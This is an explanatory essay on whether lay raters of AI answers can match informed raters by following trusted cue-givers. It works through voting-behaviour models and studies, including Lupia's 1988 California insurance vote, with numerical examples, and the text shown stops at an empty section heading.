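# Whether non-expert raters who rely on trusted cue-givers can match the judgments of informed raters

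## Who the raters are, what a cue is, and what is claimed

Cue-taking means judging a matter by following a trusted source instead of studying the matter itself. For example, a voter who knows nothing about a ballot measure might vote the way a newspaper or union she trusts recommends. Some political scientists argue that, under certain conditions, people who do this reach the same judgment they would have reached with full knowledge. The argument was made about elections, as was most of the evidence for and against it. Lay people now also rate the answers of AI systems, often on subjects they have never studied, and developers use the ratings to train and compare those systems. It is less settled whether the argument applies to these raters.

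A useful case is the 1988 election in which Californians voted on five competing car insurance measures. According to Lupia (2004), a political scientist who surveyed voters there, premiums were high and rising fast, the industry was exempt from antitrust law, the legislature was at a stalemate, and the contest cost over $80 million. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was involved.

Suppose a similar measure is on the ballot today, one that would cap premiums, and someone asks a chatbot whether it is a good idea. The chatbot answers favorably, saying that most drivers would pay less and few insurers would leave the state. Ruth is shown this answer and has to mark how far she agrees with the statement "I approve of this AI response". She has never studied insurance law and cannot tell whether insurers would leave. She knows only that a consumer group supports the measure.

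Ruth is a rater, a person asked to judge an item. The item here is an AI answer, but it could be the measure itself or a news story. An informed rater knows the facts that bear on the judgment, such as how low the ceiling is and what insurers did when other states imposed one. The consumer group is a cue-giver, and its endorsement is a cue, a short signal that Ruth can use instead of reading the measure. On ballot measures, the cue is typically an endorsement for or against, according to the law review article *Voters' Use of Endorsements* (2013). For a news story, it might be a fact-checker's label.

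Ruth's orientation is the set of values and interests that determines which outcomes she prefers on this issue. She drives to work, has little money to spare, and cares more about drivers' bills than about insurers' profits. Her policy preference is what she wants done about the issue. She wants the state to hold premiums down. Both are distinct from her party, since she could hold them as a Republican or as a Democrat.

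Orientation also determines the right comparison for Ruth, which is an informed rater who shares her orientation, not informed people in general. A shareholder in an insurance company could read the same answer, know every fact about the measure, and still disapprove.

Nobody has endorsed the chatbot's answer, so Ruth has to infer that it is good from the consumer group's endorsement of the measure. That inference can fail, because an answer can favor the right side and still rest on an invented figure, which the endorsement would not expose. Voters never have to make this inference, so studies of voting do not cover it.

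### How lay people come to rate AI answers

Ruth's task uses an approval scale. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, put the same statement to 7,434 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for survey participants. For each of four contested issues, such as gun control or abortion, participants gave their position and then read one AI response without knowing which model had produced it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including that the response was fair and that they would use the model in future, on a five-point scale from Strongly Disagree to Strongly Agree. The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, and averaged them separately for each side of the issue.

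Paired preferences ask for less. The rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Developers use such picks in training: they fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will choose, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. The usual assumption is that each answer has a score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

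1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The chance is one half when the scores are equal and about 73% when the gap is 1. The formula has no term for what the rater knows, so a pick by an actuary, a pick by someone following a consumer group and a coin toss all count equally unless the developer adds something to tell them apart.

Crowd votes come from volunteers. On public comparison sites, anyone can type a question, read the replies of two unnamed models and vote for one. The operators turn the votes into a ranking. Some social media platforms let users vote on whether a corrective note beneath a post is helpful.

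Developers could ask experts instead, and sometimes do, but the number of responses and the range of topics make this difficult. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues completed 29,736 readings of AI responses across 20 issues. If a careful specialist needed five minutes per reading, which is only a guess, the work would take nearly 2,500 hours. It would also require specialists in policing, school vouchers, abortion and the minimum wage.

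A deeper obstacle to relying on experts is that many questions depend on values. An insurance expert can tell Ruth what a ceiling would do to premiums, but has no special authority on whether lower premiums are worth having fewer insurers to choose from. Stray and colleagues chose issues on which people's values differ, and they argue that such questions have no single objective answer. They concede that approval is not the same as truth, but they also wanted to know which answers people on both sides would accept, and a panel of experts cannot stand in for the public on that. Lay raters are therefore likely to remain in use, so it matters how well they can judge without first becoming experts.

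### Why people stay uninformed

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) gives the classic explanation of political ignorance, which does not depend on voters being lazy or stupid. Downs treated information as costing time and money, and asked when a voter gets enough back to justify the expense. By "rational" he meant efficient, or taking only actions whose extra return exceeds their extra cost.

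A voter gains very little from knowing more. Knowledge helps Ruth vote correctly, but a correct vote changes what happens to her only if it decides the election. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *B* the value to her of the right outcome, and *c* the cost of learning which outcome that is. Studying is worthwhile only if *p* × *B* is greater than *c*. Suppose the right outcome is worth $1,000 to Ruth and her vote has a one in a million chance of being decisive. Her expected gain is a tenth of a cent, far less than the cost of spending an hour reading the measure. Downs concluded that it would be irrational for most citizens to acquire political information in order to vote. They do better to rely on information they get free, such as from small talk with friends or the car radio.

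Downs allowed that some people have reasons to become informed. They may enjoy it, expect a very close result, want to sway other voters, or lobby the government on a policy that affects their income. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but other citizens get that benefit whether or not they do any reading themselves, so they leave the reading to others. Governments cannot easily require citizens to be informed, because nobody agrees on how much a citizen should know or how to measure it.

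Downs wrote about elections, so applying his argument to people who rate AI answers is an inference. A rater, unlike a voter, has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. In the study by Stray and colleagues, each of the 1,600 responses received around 19 readings, so one participant could shift a response's average by as much as 5 points out of 100. But the other factor, *B*, is very small for the rater. Ruth will probably never use the system she is rating, and if she is paid a fixed sum per task, an hour spent studying insurance law lowers her hourly wage. Her incentive to study is therefore as weak as the voter's, though for a different reason. Developers can change this by paying for accuracy, but only where they already know the right answer.

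Downs also remarked that a government seeking votes responds to voters' opinions about their welfare rather than to their actual welfare. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings is in much the same position with respect to the raters.

### Shortcuts in place of knowledge

The idea that people may not need to study an issue to judge it well has roots in the 1940s, when researchers at Columbia University studied presidential campaigns and found that voters knew little about government. Those voters relied on party loyalty and on conversations with better-informed acquaintances. Information from the mass media reached them largely through these conversations.

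Downs gave these habits an economic rationale. Comparing parties on every issue takes a great deal of time, so a voter can compare their ideologies instead, as samples of everything else the parties stand for. The method works only if a party's ideology predicts its conduct. Downs thought competition would ensure this, because voters desert a party that suddenly abandons its ideology.

A voter can also leave the whole judgment to someone else. *How Rational Citizens Reduce Information Costs* (2008), a reader's notes on a chapter of Downs's 1957 book, lists three conditions under which this is sensible. The delegate should have goals similar to the voter's, should have more information, and should not have judgment so much worse than the voter's that it cancels the advantage of that information. The voter then only has to decide whether the delegate knows best. According to the notes, party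 leaders make poor delegates because they want votes and care about policy only as a way of getting them.

Later theorists made the idea more exact. Boudreau (2016) describes a model of political advice, published by Randall Calvert in 1985, in which a decision maker with limited information can consult, at a cost, a source that may be biased. Grofman and Norrander, in *Efficient use of reference group cues* (1990), considered voters who see which candidates various groups endorse, including groups the voters do not identify with. When all disagreement runs along a single line, such as left to right, a voter in their model does best to follow the group he or she favors most. Even a group's refusal to endorse anyone can be informative.

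*The Reasoning Voter* (Popkin 1991) brought shortcuts to wide attention. Samuel Popkin, a political scientist who had also worked on campaigns, called the practical thinking that most people know as gut reasoning "low-information rationality". Voters do badly on civics exams, but Popkin thought the exams failed to measure what matters, which is whom voters take their cues from and how well they read candidates. In his account, voters check their opinions against those of people they trust and of national figures whose positions they have come to know. They use party loyalty as a default when they know nothing else. When a politician like Rockefeller eats a knish at a campaign stop, they take it as evidence of his attitude to an ethnic minority, and Popkin thought they were right to do so.

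Popkin added cognitive psychology to Downs's economics. A cue is useful because people draw on experience to turn a little information about a candidate into a whole scenario of what such a candidate would do in office. This can also mislead them, since the scenario may not fit the case. Popkin described some parts of the theory as conjecture that nobody had yet tested.

Popkin's voters were mostly choosing among presidential candidates, whom they could watch for months, while Ruth has a few minutes to judge a page of text. Still, the habit of using shortcuts may well be general. Lau and Redlawsk (2001) trace the literature on political shortcuts to a view of people as "cognitive misers", who save mental effort in every part of their lives, including politics. If that view is right, raters of AI answers will also use shortcuts, whether or not anyone offers them good ones.

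### The claim and its four conditions

The claim is that a rater who lacks the relevant facts can give the verdict an informed rater with the same orientation would give, by following a cue-giver, provided that:

- the rater shares the cue-giver's orientation, or at least knows what it is;
- the cue-giver knows the subject;
- the cue-giver has reason to be truthful;
- the rater knows what he or she wants.

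Its best-known version comes from *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994), a study of the California insurance vote. In an earlier paper, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia (1991) used a formal model to argue that the result of a ballot measure matches what a fully informed majority would want only when voters have enough chances to take cues from credible participants. Otherwise, even rational voters can end up supporting the alternative that is worst for them.

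Suppose Ruth has heard only that the insurers' trade association opposes the measure. She does not share the association's orientation, but she knows it, and can reason that a measure insurers dislike is probably good for drivers. That is why the condition on orientation says "or at least knows". This inference is less reliable than following a friend, though. A badly drafted ceiling could hurt both insurers and drivers, and Ruth would then be wrong to treat the association's opposition as a reason to support the measure.

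A cue-giver can want exactly what Ruth wants and still be no use to her. The consumer group may have plenty of lawyers but nobody who can estimate what insurers will do. Or it may know the answer but have a reason to slant it, if a fight with the insurance industry brings in donations. Downs pointed out that persuaders can sway uncertain voters without lying, by giving them only the favorable facts. A campaign committee that disbands after the vote has much less to lose by doing this than a party, which has a reputation to protect at the next election.

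The condition that raters know what they want may be harder to meet than it looks. Downs assumed it. In his model, citizens' political tastes are fixed, and ignorance only makes it harder to see which vote serves them. Yet a passage from his book, reproduced by the economics blogger DBx (2017), describes an ill-informed voter who "refuses to get enough information to discover his true views". The two are consistent if "true views" means the verdict the voter would reach with the facts in hand. Popkin raises a harder problem by quoting psychologists who hold that people construct their preferences as they are asked about them. If Ruth has no settled view on whether cheap insurance matters more than a wide choice of insurers, she cannot tell which group is on her side, and whichever group she happens to follow will decide what she wants as well as how to get it.

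None of the four conditions mentions trust, although the claim is about sources that people trust. Trust is Ruth's attitude, but whether the consumer group deserves it depends on what the group knows, whom it serves and what it stands to gain. Ruth may trust a committee with a reassuring name that insurers set up and paid for, in which case the cue leaves her worse off than a guess might have. Or she may dismiss a sound recommendation because she dislikes the person who made it, and learn nothing. For the claim to hold, Ruth has to follow the sources that meet the conditions and ignore those that do not, while knowing very little about insurance. Asking her how much she trusts the consumer group would not show whether she can do this.

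## Why following a trusted source could give the informed verdict

When all four conditions hold, it follows logically that Ruth will agree with an informed rater. To see why, suppose a comparison site shows her two answers about the premium ceiling and asks her to pick the better one, and the consumer group has endorsed one of them.

1. Given the facts, one answer serves Ruth's orientation better than the other, and an informed rater with her orientation would pick it.
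2. The consumer group shares her orientation, so the same answer serves the group better too.
3. The group knows the subject, so it can tell which answer that is.
4. The group is truthful, so it endorses that answer.
5. Ruth knows what she wants, so she can recognize the group as one that shares her orientation, and she picks the answer it endorses.

Her pick is then the informed rater's pick, although she could not explain what is good about it.

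Each condition supports a different step, and the argument fails if any one is missing. A group with a different orientation, even if honest and expert, will endorse the answer that suits somebody else. A like-minded group may still endorse the worse answer, by mistake if it does not know the subject or on purpose if it has a reason to mislead. And if Ruth is wrong about what she wants, she will choose a group that fits what she thinks she wants. She is unlikely to notice this last failure, because the group's advice will keep agreeing with her mistaken view.

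The argument as stated treats each condition as either met or not, but real sources meet the conditions only in part. We need a model to work out how much agreement Ruth loses when a condition partly fails.

### Two answers on a line

We can place every view about premiums on a line from 0 (the strictest possible ceiling) to 1 (no ceiling). Ruth's view is at 0.40. Each of the two answers also has a position, which depends on the policy it favors, and she prefers the one closer to her own view. She knows which answer is the left one (closer to 0), but not the position of either.

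Ruth does not need to know that much. The political theorists McKelvey and Ordeshook (1984) pointed out in *Rational expectations in elections* that only the midpoint between the two answers matters. If the answers lie at 0.20 and 0.80, the midpoint is 0.50, and everyone below 0.50 prefers the left answer. Ruth should pick the left answer whenever the midpoint is above 0.40 and the right answer whenever it is below. If the midpoint is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line and she has no cue, her best policy is to choose the left answer every time, which gives the informed verdict 60% of the time.

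The example also includes two sources that know exactly where both answers lie. The consumer group is at 0.50 because it worries slightly more than Ruth does about insurers leaving the state. The insurers' trade association is at 0.90. The table shows which answer each source would prefer and which Ruth would choose if she were informed.

| Midpoint | Chance | Ruth (0.40) | Consumer group (0.50) | Insurers (0.90) |
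|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 40% | right | right | right |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 10% | left | right | right |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 40% | left | left | right |
| Above 0.90 | 10% | left | left | left |

Ruth and the consumer group disagree only when the midpoint falls between them, as in the second row. She matches the informed verdict 90% of the time by following the group. Grofman and Norrander proved that, in general, under the same assumptions, the chance of a match is 1 minus the distance between the voter and the source. Her mistakes are also small. When the midpoint lies between 0.40 and 0.50, she is close to indifferent, and the answer she wrongly picks is at most 0.20 farther from her than the other.

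Suppose next that the group knows less than it thinks, and misreads the answers 10% of the time, so that it endorses the one it would have rejected. Ruth now matches the informed verdict when the group reads correctly and agrees with her, and also when it misreads in a case where they would have disagreed, because the two errors cancel:

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82.

The match has fallen to 82%. If the group misread the answers more than 37.5% of the time, Ruth would do better to ignore the group and always choose the left answer.

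Finally, suppose Ruth is wrong about herself. She stands at 0.40 but believes she stands at 0.55, perhaps because she has never thought about what she would give up for a lower premium. She finds a source at 0.55 and follows it. The source is 0.15 away from her real position, so if it were perfectly informed, she would match the informed verdict 85% of the time. If the source also misreads the answers 10% of the time, she would match it 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 78%, of the time. In this example, her mistake about herself lowers the match rate less than the group's misreading did, although a bigger mistake would lower it more.

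In this model, consulting a second, more distant source does not make Ruth right more often. Say a drivers' union stands at 0.20. When the union and the consumer group agree, which happens 70% of the time, Ruth can be certain that they are right, because she stands between them. When they disagree, she should follow the consumer group, which is closer to her, and she will be right two times in three. Overall she is right 90% of the time, the same as with the consumer group alone. Grofman and Norrander showed that this always happens when the second source is farther away than the first, although the second source does let the voter know when she is safe. The result depends on sources that never misread. They also cite Miller's argument that voters who sample more cues are more likely to be right, just as a jury is more reliable than one juror. That argument is stronger when sources make separate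 mistakes.

### Distant sources and opposed sources

Ruth should not follow the insurers' association blindly. She and the association agree only in the top and bottom rows of the table, so following it would give her the informed verdict 50% of the time. She would do better by always choosing the left answer, which matches the informed verdict 60% of the time.

Yet one of the association's two possible endorsements is conclusive. The association prefers the left answer only when the midpoint is above 0.90, and then Ruth, at 0.40, must prefer it too. If even the insurers favor the answer that leans toward a ceiling, the other answer must be far too hostile to ceilings for her. An endorsement of the right answer is much weaker evidence. It implies only that the midpoint is below 0.90, and within that range the chance that Ruth would prefer the right answer is 0.40 out of 0.90, or 44%, so she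 should still choose the left one. An endorsement of the left answer makes her more confident, but she chooses that answer whichever one the association endorses, and her match stays at 60%.

According to Grofman and Norrander, a voter should accept a right-hand source's recommendation of the right-hand option only if the source is closer to her than she is to the left end of the line. Ruth should therefore accept it only from a source below 0.80.

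A source with an extreme position on the other side would be more useful to Ruth. At 0.10, it would endorse the left answer nine times out of ten, which she would have chosen anyway. The tenth time, it would endorse the right answer, and she could be certain that the right answer was better for her too. Following it would raise her match to 70%.

Using a model of political advice, Calvert (1985) found that under certain reasonable conditions it is best to seek out advisers biased toward what one already favors, even if their advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear. The result depends on surprising endorsements. As Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing*, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

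An adviser who shares a rater's bias can be more useful to her than a neutral one. For example, Ruth starts out 60% sure that the left-hand answer is better. A neutral but poor adviser recommends the right-hand answer 55% of the time when it is better and 45% of the time when it is worse. If he recommends it, the chance that it is better rises only from 40% to about 45%, so Ruth should still choose the left-hand answer. An adviser biased toward the left recommends the right-hand answer 15% of the time when it is better and 5% of the time when it is worse. Both advisers are 10 points more likely to recommend that answer when it is better, but the biased adviser's recommendation raises the chance that it is better to 67%, so Ruth should switch. Following him raises her overall chance of choosing the better answer from 60% to 63%, while the neutral adviser doesn't improve it. Listening mainly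 to one's own side may therefore be a sensible use of limited time, as long as the listener changes her mind when her side unexpectedly favors the other answer.

Doing the opposite of whatever the insurers recommend doesn't help Ruth either. She and the association disagree in the two middle rows of the table, so reversing its advice gives a 50% match, the same as following it. Moving the association to 1.0 would raise the figure to 60%, which only equals her result with no cue. Grofman and Norrander conclude that reversing a distant group's advice is of little value to someone who already knows which option is farther left. If she doesn't know, the group's endorsement can help her find out.

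The reversal fails because the association is far from Ruth on the line but not opposed to her. When both answers lean heavily toward one end, Ruth and the association often prefer the same one. An opposed source, such as someone who gains every dollar Ruth loses by choosing badly, prefers whichever answer she likes less, wherever the midpoint falls. No position on the line produces those preferences, since even a source at 1.0 agrees with Ruth whenever the midpoint is below 0.40. If an opposed source states its real preference, Ruth can choose the other answer and match the informed verdict every time.

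Doing the opposite of what an opposed source recommends works only while the source does not expect it. If it did, it would recommend the answer it wanted Ruth to avoid. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the standard result that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss and both act strategically, their communication is no more useful than noise. Ruth could still learn from an opposed source that was not addressing her, for instance by reading a memo meant for its allies.

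Distant groups can also be more useful when they endorse selectively. Suppose the insurers' association endorses only answers within 0.10 of its own position, and stays silent if both answers qualify or neither does. An endorsed answer then lies at 0.80 or above and its rival below 0.80. Their midpoint is at least 0.40, so Ruth can safely reject whatever the association endorses. Grofman and Norrander call such an endorsement a near-certain cue to vote the other way. An endorsement is much weaker evidence if the association will endorse the closer of two answers even when it dislikes both.

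### Cues that give only a direction

Ruth knows which answer is the left one, but a real rater might not. An endorsement supplies this information in *Elections with limited information* (McKelvey and Ordeshook, 1985). Most voters in the paper's model do not know where the two candidates stand, but they work out from an interest group's endorsement which one is farther left. They also see opinion polls and know how left-wing they are compared with everyone else. McKelvey and Ordeshook proved that as long as some fraction of voters is informed, however small, voting can settle only when everyone votes as if fully informed.

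An example in McKelvey and Ordeshook's 1984 paper shows the mechanism. Half the voters are informed, and 30% of those prefer the left candidate. The uninformed half split evenly, so the first poll gives the left candidate 40%. One uninformed voter knows that 45% of the electorate is to her left. She assumes that the left candidate's supporters are the leftmost 40%, which excludes her, so she mistakenly backs the candidate on the right. But many other uninformed voters are well to the left, and after seeing the poll, 70% of the uninformed back the left candidate. This raises the left candidate's share to 50% in the second poll. She now falls within the leftmost 50%, so she switches to the left candidate, who is the correct choice for her. The polls keep shifting until no voter wants to change.

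In this model, uninformed voters take their cue from informed voters, whose preferences they infer from poll totals. People who rate AI answers alone have no such polls. A similar process might start if developers showed raters one another's verdicts, but that is an inference from the model, and raters would need to know where they stand compared with the rest.

Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, modeled votes on ballot measures rather than candidates. Voters know the current law, and one proposer chooses the measure that will compete with it. An endorser the voters know to be perfectly reliable tells them only whether the measure is to the left or the right of the current law.

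Suppose the law stands at 0.60 and the measure is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line. Ruth, at 0.40, would prefer the measure if it lies between 0.20 and 0.60. Without a cue she should vote to keep the law, and she would be right 60% of the time. If she learns that the measure lies to the right of the law, she knows it is worse for her. Lupia calls people in this situation "opposite voters", because the proposal moves the law away from them, and they never make a mistake. If she learns that it lies to the left, the chance that she prefers it is two in three, so she should vote for it, though it might go too far. Learning the direction therefore raises from 60% to 80% the chance that she votes as she would if fully informed.

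Lupia found a second cue in the proponent's spending. The average successful proponent of a California initiative spent $755,000 to qualify it for the November 1988 ballot. Nobody would pay that much for a trivial change, so voters who are nearly content with the current law can infer that the measure goes too far for them and reject it. Raters of AI answers probably lack this cue, since a chatbot produces an extreme answer as easily as a moderate one.

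Voters' ignorance is still a concern when cues are good, because it affects what gets proposed. In Lupia's model, when voters are unsure what a measure contains, the proposer's best strategy is to propose exactly what he or she wants, regardless of voters' preferences. A reliable endorsement can help voters defeat a proposal that moves the law away from what the majority wants, but it does not make the proposer more moderate. Lupia also acknowledged that real cues are often not perfectly credible.

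### Sources that can lie

In the examples with two answers, the sources mostly endorsed the answer they preferred. A source has no reason to do otherwise when the rater follows its endorsement, because naming its favorite is the best way to get it picked. This changes when the rater has to choose a point on a scale, as Ruth does when she marks how much she approves of one answer. A source that likes the answer slightly more than she does then has a reason to exaggerate.

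Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a receiver can still learn from a sender who exaggerates. In their model, a better-informed sender who faces no penalty for lying sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but confirmed the theorem with a sound proof.

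Suppose that an answer could deserve any level of approval from Ruth between 0 and 1, with each level equally likely, and that the consumer group knows the level but would like her to give 0.10 more. If she believed its exact figures, it would add 0.10 to each. Once she learned to subtract 0.10, it would add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing. The group can still inform her with two broad grades, "poor" for answers that deserve less than 0.30 and "good" for the rest. Ruth gives the middle of each range, 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". The group has no reason to misgrade an answer at the border, because it would like her to give 0.40 to an answer that deserves 0.30, and 0.40 is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If the group wanted only 0.02 more than an answer deserved, it could use five grades. If it wanted at least 0.25 more, she would learn nothing from its grades.

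Sobel and Crawford proved under more general assumptions that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided that they settle on the outcome with the most ranges. Before the sender learns the facts, both sides would prefer that outcome, so the sender also suffers from being disbelieved. Their result, though not about raters, suggests that a gap in orientation matters differently on an approval scale than in a pick between two answers. With a gap of 0.10, Ruth loses a tenth of her matches in the pick, while on the scale she can learn only whether the answer is poor or good.

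Most sources lose something by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cases ranging from those where a sender loses nothing by lying to those where the receiver can verify the information, so the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. A fact-checker with a reputation to lose is somewhere in between.

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when a listener should believe a speaker. In the model, as Lupia described it in later slides, the listener chooses between two options, and the speaker tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She is unsure which option is better for her, whether the speaker shares her interests, and whether he knows anything. If she believes him, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth when their interests are common and lies when they conflict. She should believe him only if she thinks the chance that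 they have common interests is above one half and the chance that he is knowledgeable is above zero.

These are minimum requirements, and Ruth's prior view can raise them. She might be 60% sure that the left answer is better, with a mistake in either direction being equally bad for her. In that case, even a speaker who certainly knows the truth should be able to change her mind only if she thinks the chance of common interests is above 60%.

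The requirement about knowledge looks surprisingly weak, given that the consumer group's misreadings made Ruth match the informed raters less often. But a speaker in this model who knows nothing is aware of it, so if he shares Ruth's interests, he does no harm because he recommends what she would have chosen anyway. The consumer group was confident in its misreadings.

When Ruth doubts that she and the speaker share interests, outside forces can still give her reason to trust him. A large enough penalty for lying, or a high enough chance that someone will check the claim and reveal the truth, removes his reason to lie. If speaking takes money or effort, his choice to speak can show how much he has at stake. These forces have to be strong and visible. In Boudreau's (2007) laboratory tests, reported in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart*, an endorser's statements consistently helped people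 only when the endorser's incentives were clear.

Lupia and McCubbins also distinguished being persuaded from learning, which explains why trust was not one of the four conditions. Ruth is persuaded if she *thinks* the speaker knows the subject and shares her interests. She learns enough to choose well only if she is right about both, or if a penalty or a check keeps the speaker honest.

### What the numbers take for granted

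The 90% figure depends on one dimension, two options and known positions. An answer about insurance can vary in how well it is reasoned as well as in whether it favors a ceiling, and a source that agrees with Ruth about ceilings may care much less than she does about invented figures. McKelvey and Ordeshook extended their model to several issues, but this required more assumptions. Voters see polls broken down by social group, with at least one more group than there are issues, and know how preferences are distributed in each. Within those groups, informed voters outnumber uninformed ones and have the same spread of preferences. In an example they gave where the spread differs, the election does not reach the fully informed result.

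With more than two answers, a source's endorsement shows its favorite but not how it ranks the others, so it may not help Ruth compare answers that don't include the favorite. "Known positions" means that she can place both herself and the source on the line, but real people often get these positions wrong. The example also assumes that the source endorses the answers themselves, but Ruth may know only its endorsement of the ballot measure.

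The least obvious assumption is that the midpoint could be anywhere, but chatbots may well give cautious, middle-of-the-road answers to contested questions. If both answers always lay between 0.30 and 0.60, and the midpoint were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, it would fall between Ruth and the consumer group a third of the time. Following the group would then give her the informed verdict 67% of the time, the same as if she ignored the group and always chose the left answer.

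## What it means to match an informed rater, and what voting studies show

To check whether Ruth matches an informed rater, a researcher would ideally compare her with a second Ruth who wants the same things but has studied car insurance. Lupia similarly defines a competent voter as one who makes the same choice she would have made with different information, such as more of it. Researchers can't observe that other choice, because the same person cannot be informed and uninformed at once, so they use substitutes. Some compare uninformed voters with real voters who know more. Others estimate statistically how each voter would have voted with more knowledge, check whether people chose the candidate who best fits their stated preferences, or give experts and the public the same task.

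A voter can pass one of these tests and fail another. Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023) argue in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* that the debate over shortcuts is unresolved partly because scholars have not said clearly what counts as a good decision.

### Comparing voters with better-informed voters

The best-known evidence that shortcuts work is Lupia's study of the 1988 insurance vote. The five measures, Propositions 100, 101, 103, 104 and 106, did not divide the parties, so voters could not rely on party loyalty. The campaign was also confusing. Insurers spent more than $65 million, compared with $15 million by trial lawyers and $2 million by consumer activists, and the insurers sent some of their money through organizations that looked like consumer groups.

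Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Four questions tested their knowledge, each asking which of the five measures would introduce a particular policy. The policies were:

- no-fault insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer no matter who caused the accident;
- discounts for good drivers;
- limits on the share of a settlement that lawyers can take as their fee;
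- a ban on redlining, which means charging drivers more because of the neighborhood they live in.

With four policies and five measures, the maximum score was 20, and anyone who scored at least 10 counted as well informed. Voters also said which measures they thought the insurance industry supported, and knowing the industry's position was the cue.

Lupia then compared the votes of three groups: well-informed voters who knew the industry's position, badly informed voters who knew it, and badly informed voters who did not. On Proposition 103, which Nader backed and which was the only one of the five measures to pass, badly informed voters who knew the industry's position came within one percentage point of the well-informed group's vote share. Those who did not know it were 49 points away. Across the five measures, the average gap was 1.1 points for badly informed voters who knew the industry's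 position and 27.5 points for those who did not. Lupia concluded that a widely available shortcut had allowed badly informed voters to emulate relatively well-informed ones.

They did this by voting against the insurers. The ballot had five complicated measures, and many of them may not have known whom each one would benefit, but they could have inferred it from the insurers' positions.

The result depends on Lupia's knowledge score, which was flawed because it gave respondents a point for each measure they correctly left blank as well as each one they correctly ticked. For example, only Proposition 103 banned redlining, so a voter who ticked only 103 got all 5 points for that question. A voter who wrongly ticked only Proposition 100 still got 3 points for correctly leaving three others blank, while a voter who admitted not knowing got none. Someone who left the whole grid blank would have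 scored 13 and counted as well informed.

A researcher who reanalyzed the data 25 years later simulated voters who guessed at random within reasonable limits. Of these guessers, 55.7% counted as well informed, compared with 70.6% of the real voters. The researcher then rescored everyone, adding a point for each correct tick, subtracting one for each wrong tick and ignoring blanks. With a cutoff of 2 points, half of the real voters still counted as well informed, but only 5% of the guessers did. The table shows the gap in vote share, in percentage points, between each group of badly informed voters and the well-informed voters who knew the cue.

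| Proposition | Original score, knew the cue | Original score, did not know it | Corrected score, knew the cue | Corrected score, did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The original pattern still holds, but is weaker. The average gap for voters who knew the cue rises from 1 point to 6, still far below the 26 points for those who did not. Raising the cutoff to 3 makes the pattern less regular. With that cutoff, badly informed voters who knew the cue on Proposition 103 are 10 points from the benchmark, while well-informed voters who did not know it are 7 points from it.

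Higher scores on the four questions do not show that the well-informed voters were right. The questions were all about what the measures contained, not what they would do. A voter could know that Proposition 103 banned redlining and have no idea whether premiums would fall. Many of these voters would therefore not qualify as informed raters. Both groups may also have simply disliked insurers. If voting against the industry was a mistake, the cue led both groups to make it, and their votes would still have matched.

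On the corrected score with the lower cutoff, voters who knew what was in the measures but not where the insurers stood were on average 16 points from the benchmark, much farther than the badly informed voters who had the cue. This could be strong support for shortcuts, since the cue seems to have mattered more than the details. But one could also argue that in a campaign where insurers hid behind other names, knowing what they supported was the important knowledge. In that case, the uninformed voters are the ones who lacked the cue, and they did not vote like informed people.

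Lupia's comparison also leaves out what each voter wanted. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* (Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, 2010) measured this in a study of Proposition 7, a 2008 California measure that would have required utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Student volunteers interviewed 1,002 voters outside polling places in San Diego. They asked whether the voter favored a substantial increase in renewable power even if electricity rates went up, and about eight minutes later they asked how the person had voted. They also tested whether voters knew about the 50% requirement, that the measure put no limit on bill increases, and that the utilities, which had funded a campaign of almost $30 million, opposed it.

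Burnett and colleagues counted a vote as reasoned if it agreed with the voter's stated policy preference, and 26.4% of voters failed this test. Neither knowing the facts nor knowing the utilities' position made a detectable difference to how often people voted in line with their preferences. As in Lupia's study, voters who knew the cue behaved like voters who knew the facts. But in 1988 voters who knew neither had behaved differently from the other groups, a difference that did not appear in 2008.

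The study could easily have missed a real effect, though. Only 717 interviews were complete enough to analyze, and 2.4% of those voters, or about 17 people, answered all three knowledge questions correctly. Among supporters of renewable energy, the estimated chance of a "yes" vote was 62% for people who answered all three correctly and 36% for people who knew both facts but not the utilities' position. The groups were so small that this 26-point difference was not statistically significant. Some voters may also have used a fact or a cue to decide and then forgotten it by the time of the interview.

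Most of the apparent mistakes were "no" votes. Of the voters who favored renewable energy, 35.7% voted against the measure, while 12.5% of those who did not favor it voted for it. Burnett and colleagues think many people vote "no" as a defense when a measure is complicated. They also acknowledge that Proposition 7 may have been a poor way to promote renewable energy, and that some supporters may have opposed it because they understood it better. If so, the test counts these voters' correct judgments as mistakes and the other supporters' mistaken "yes" votes as correct.

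### Estimating how each voter would vote with more knowledge

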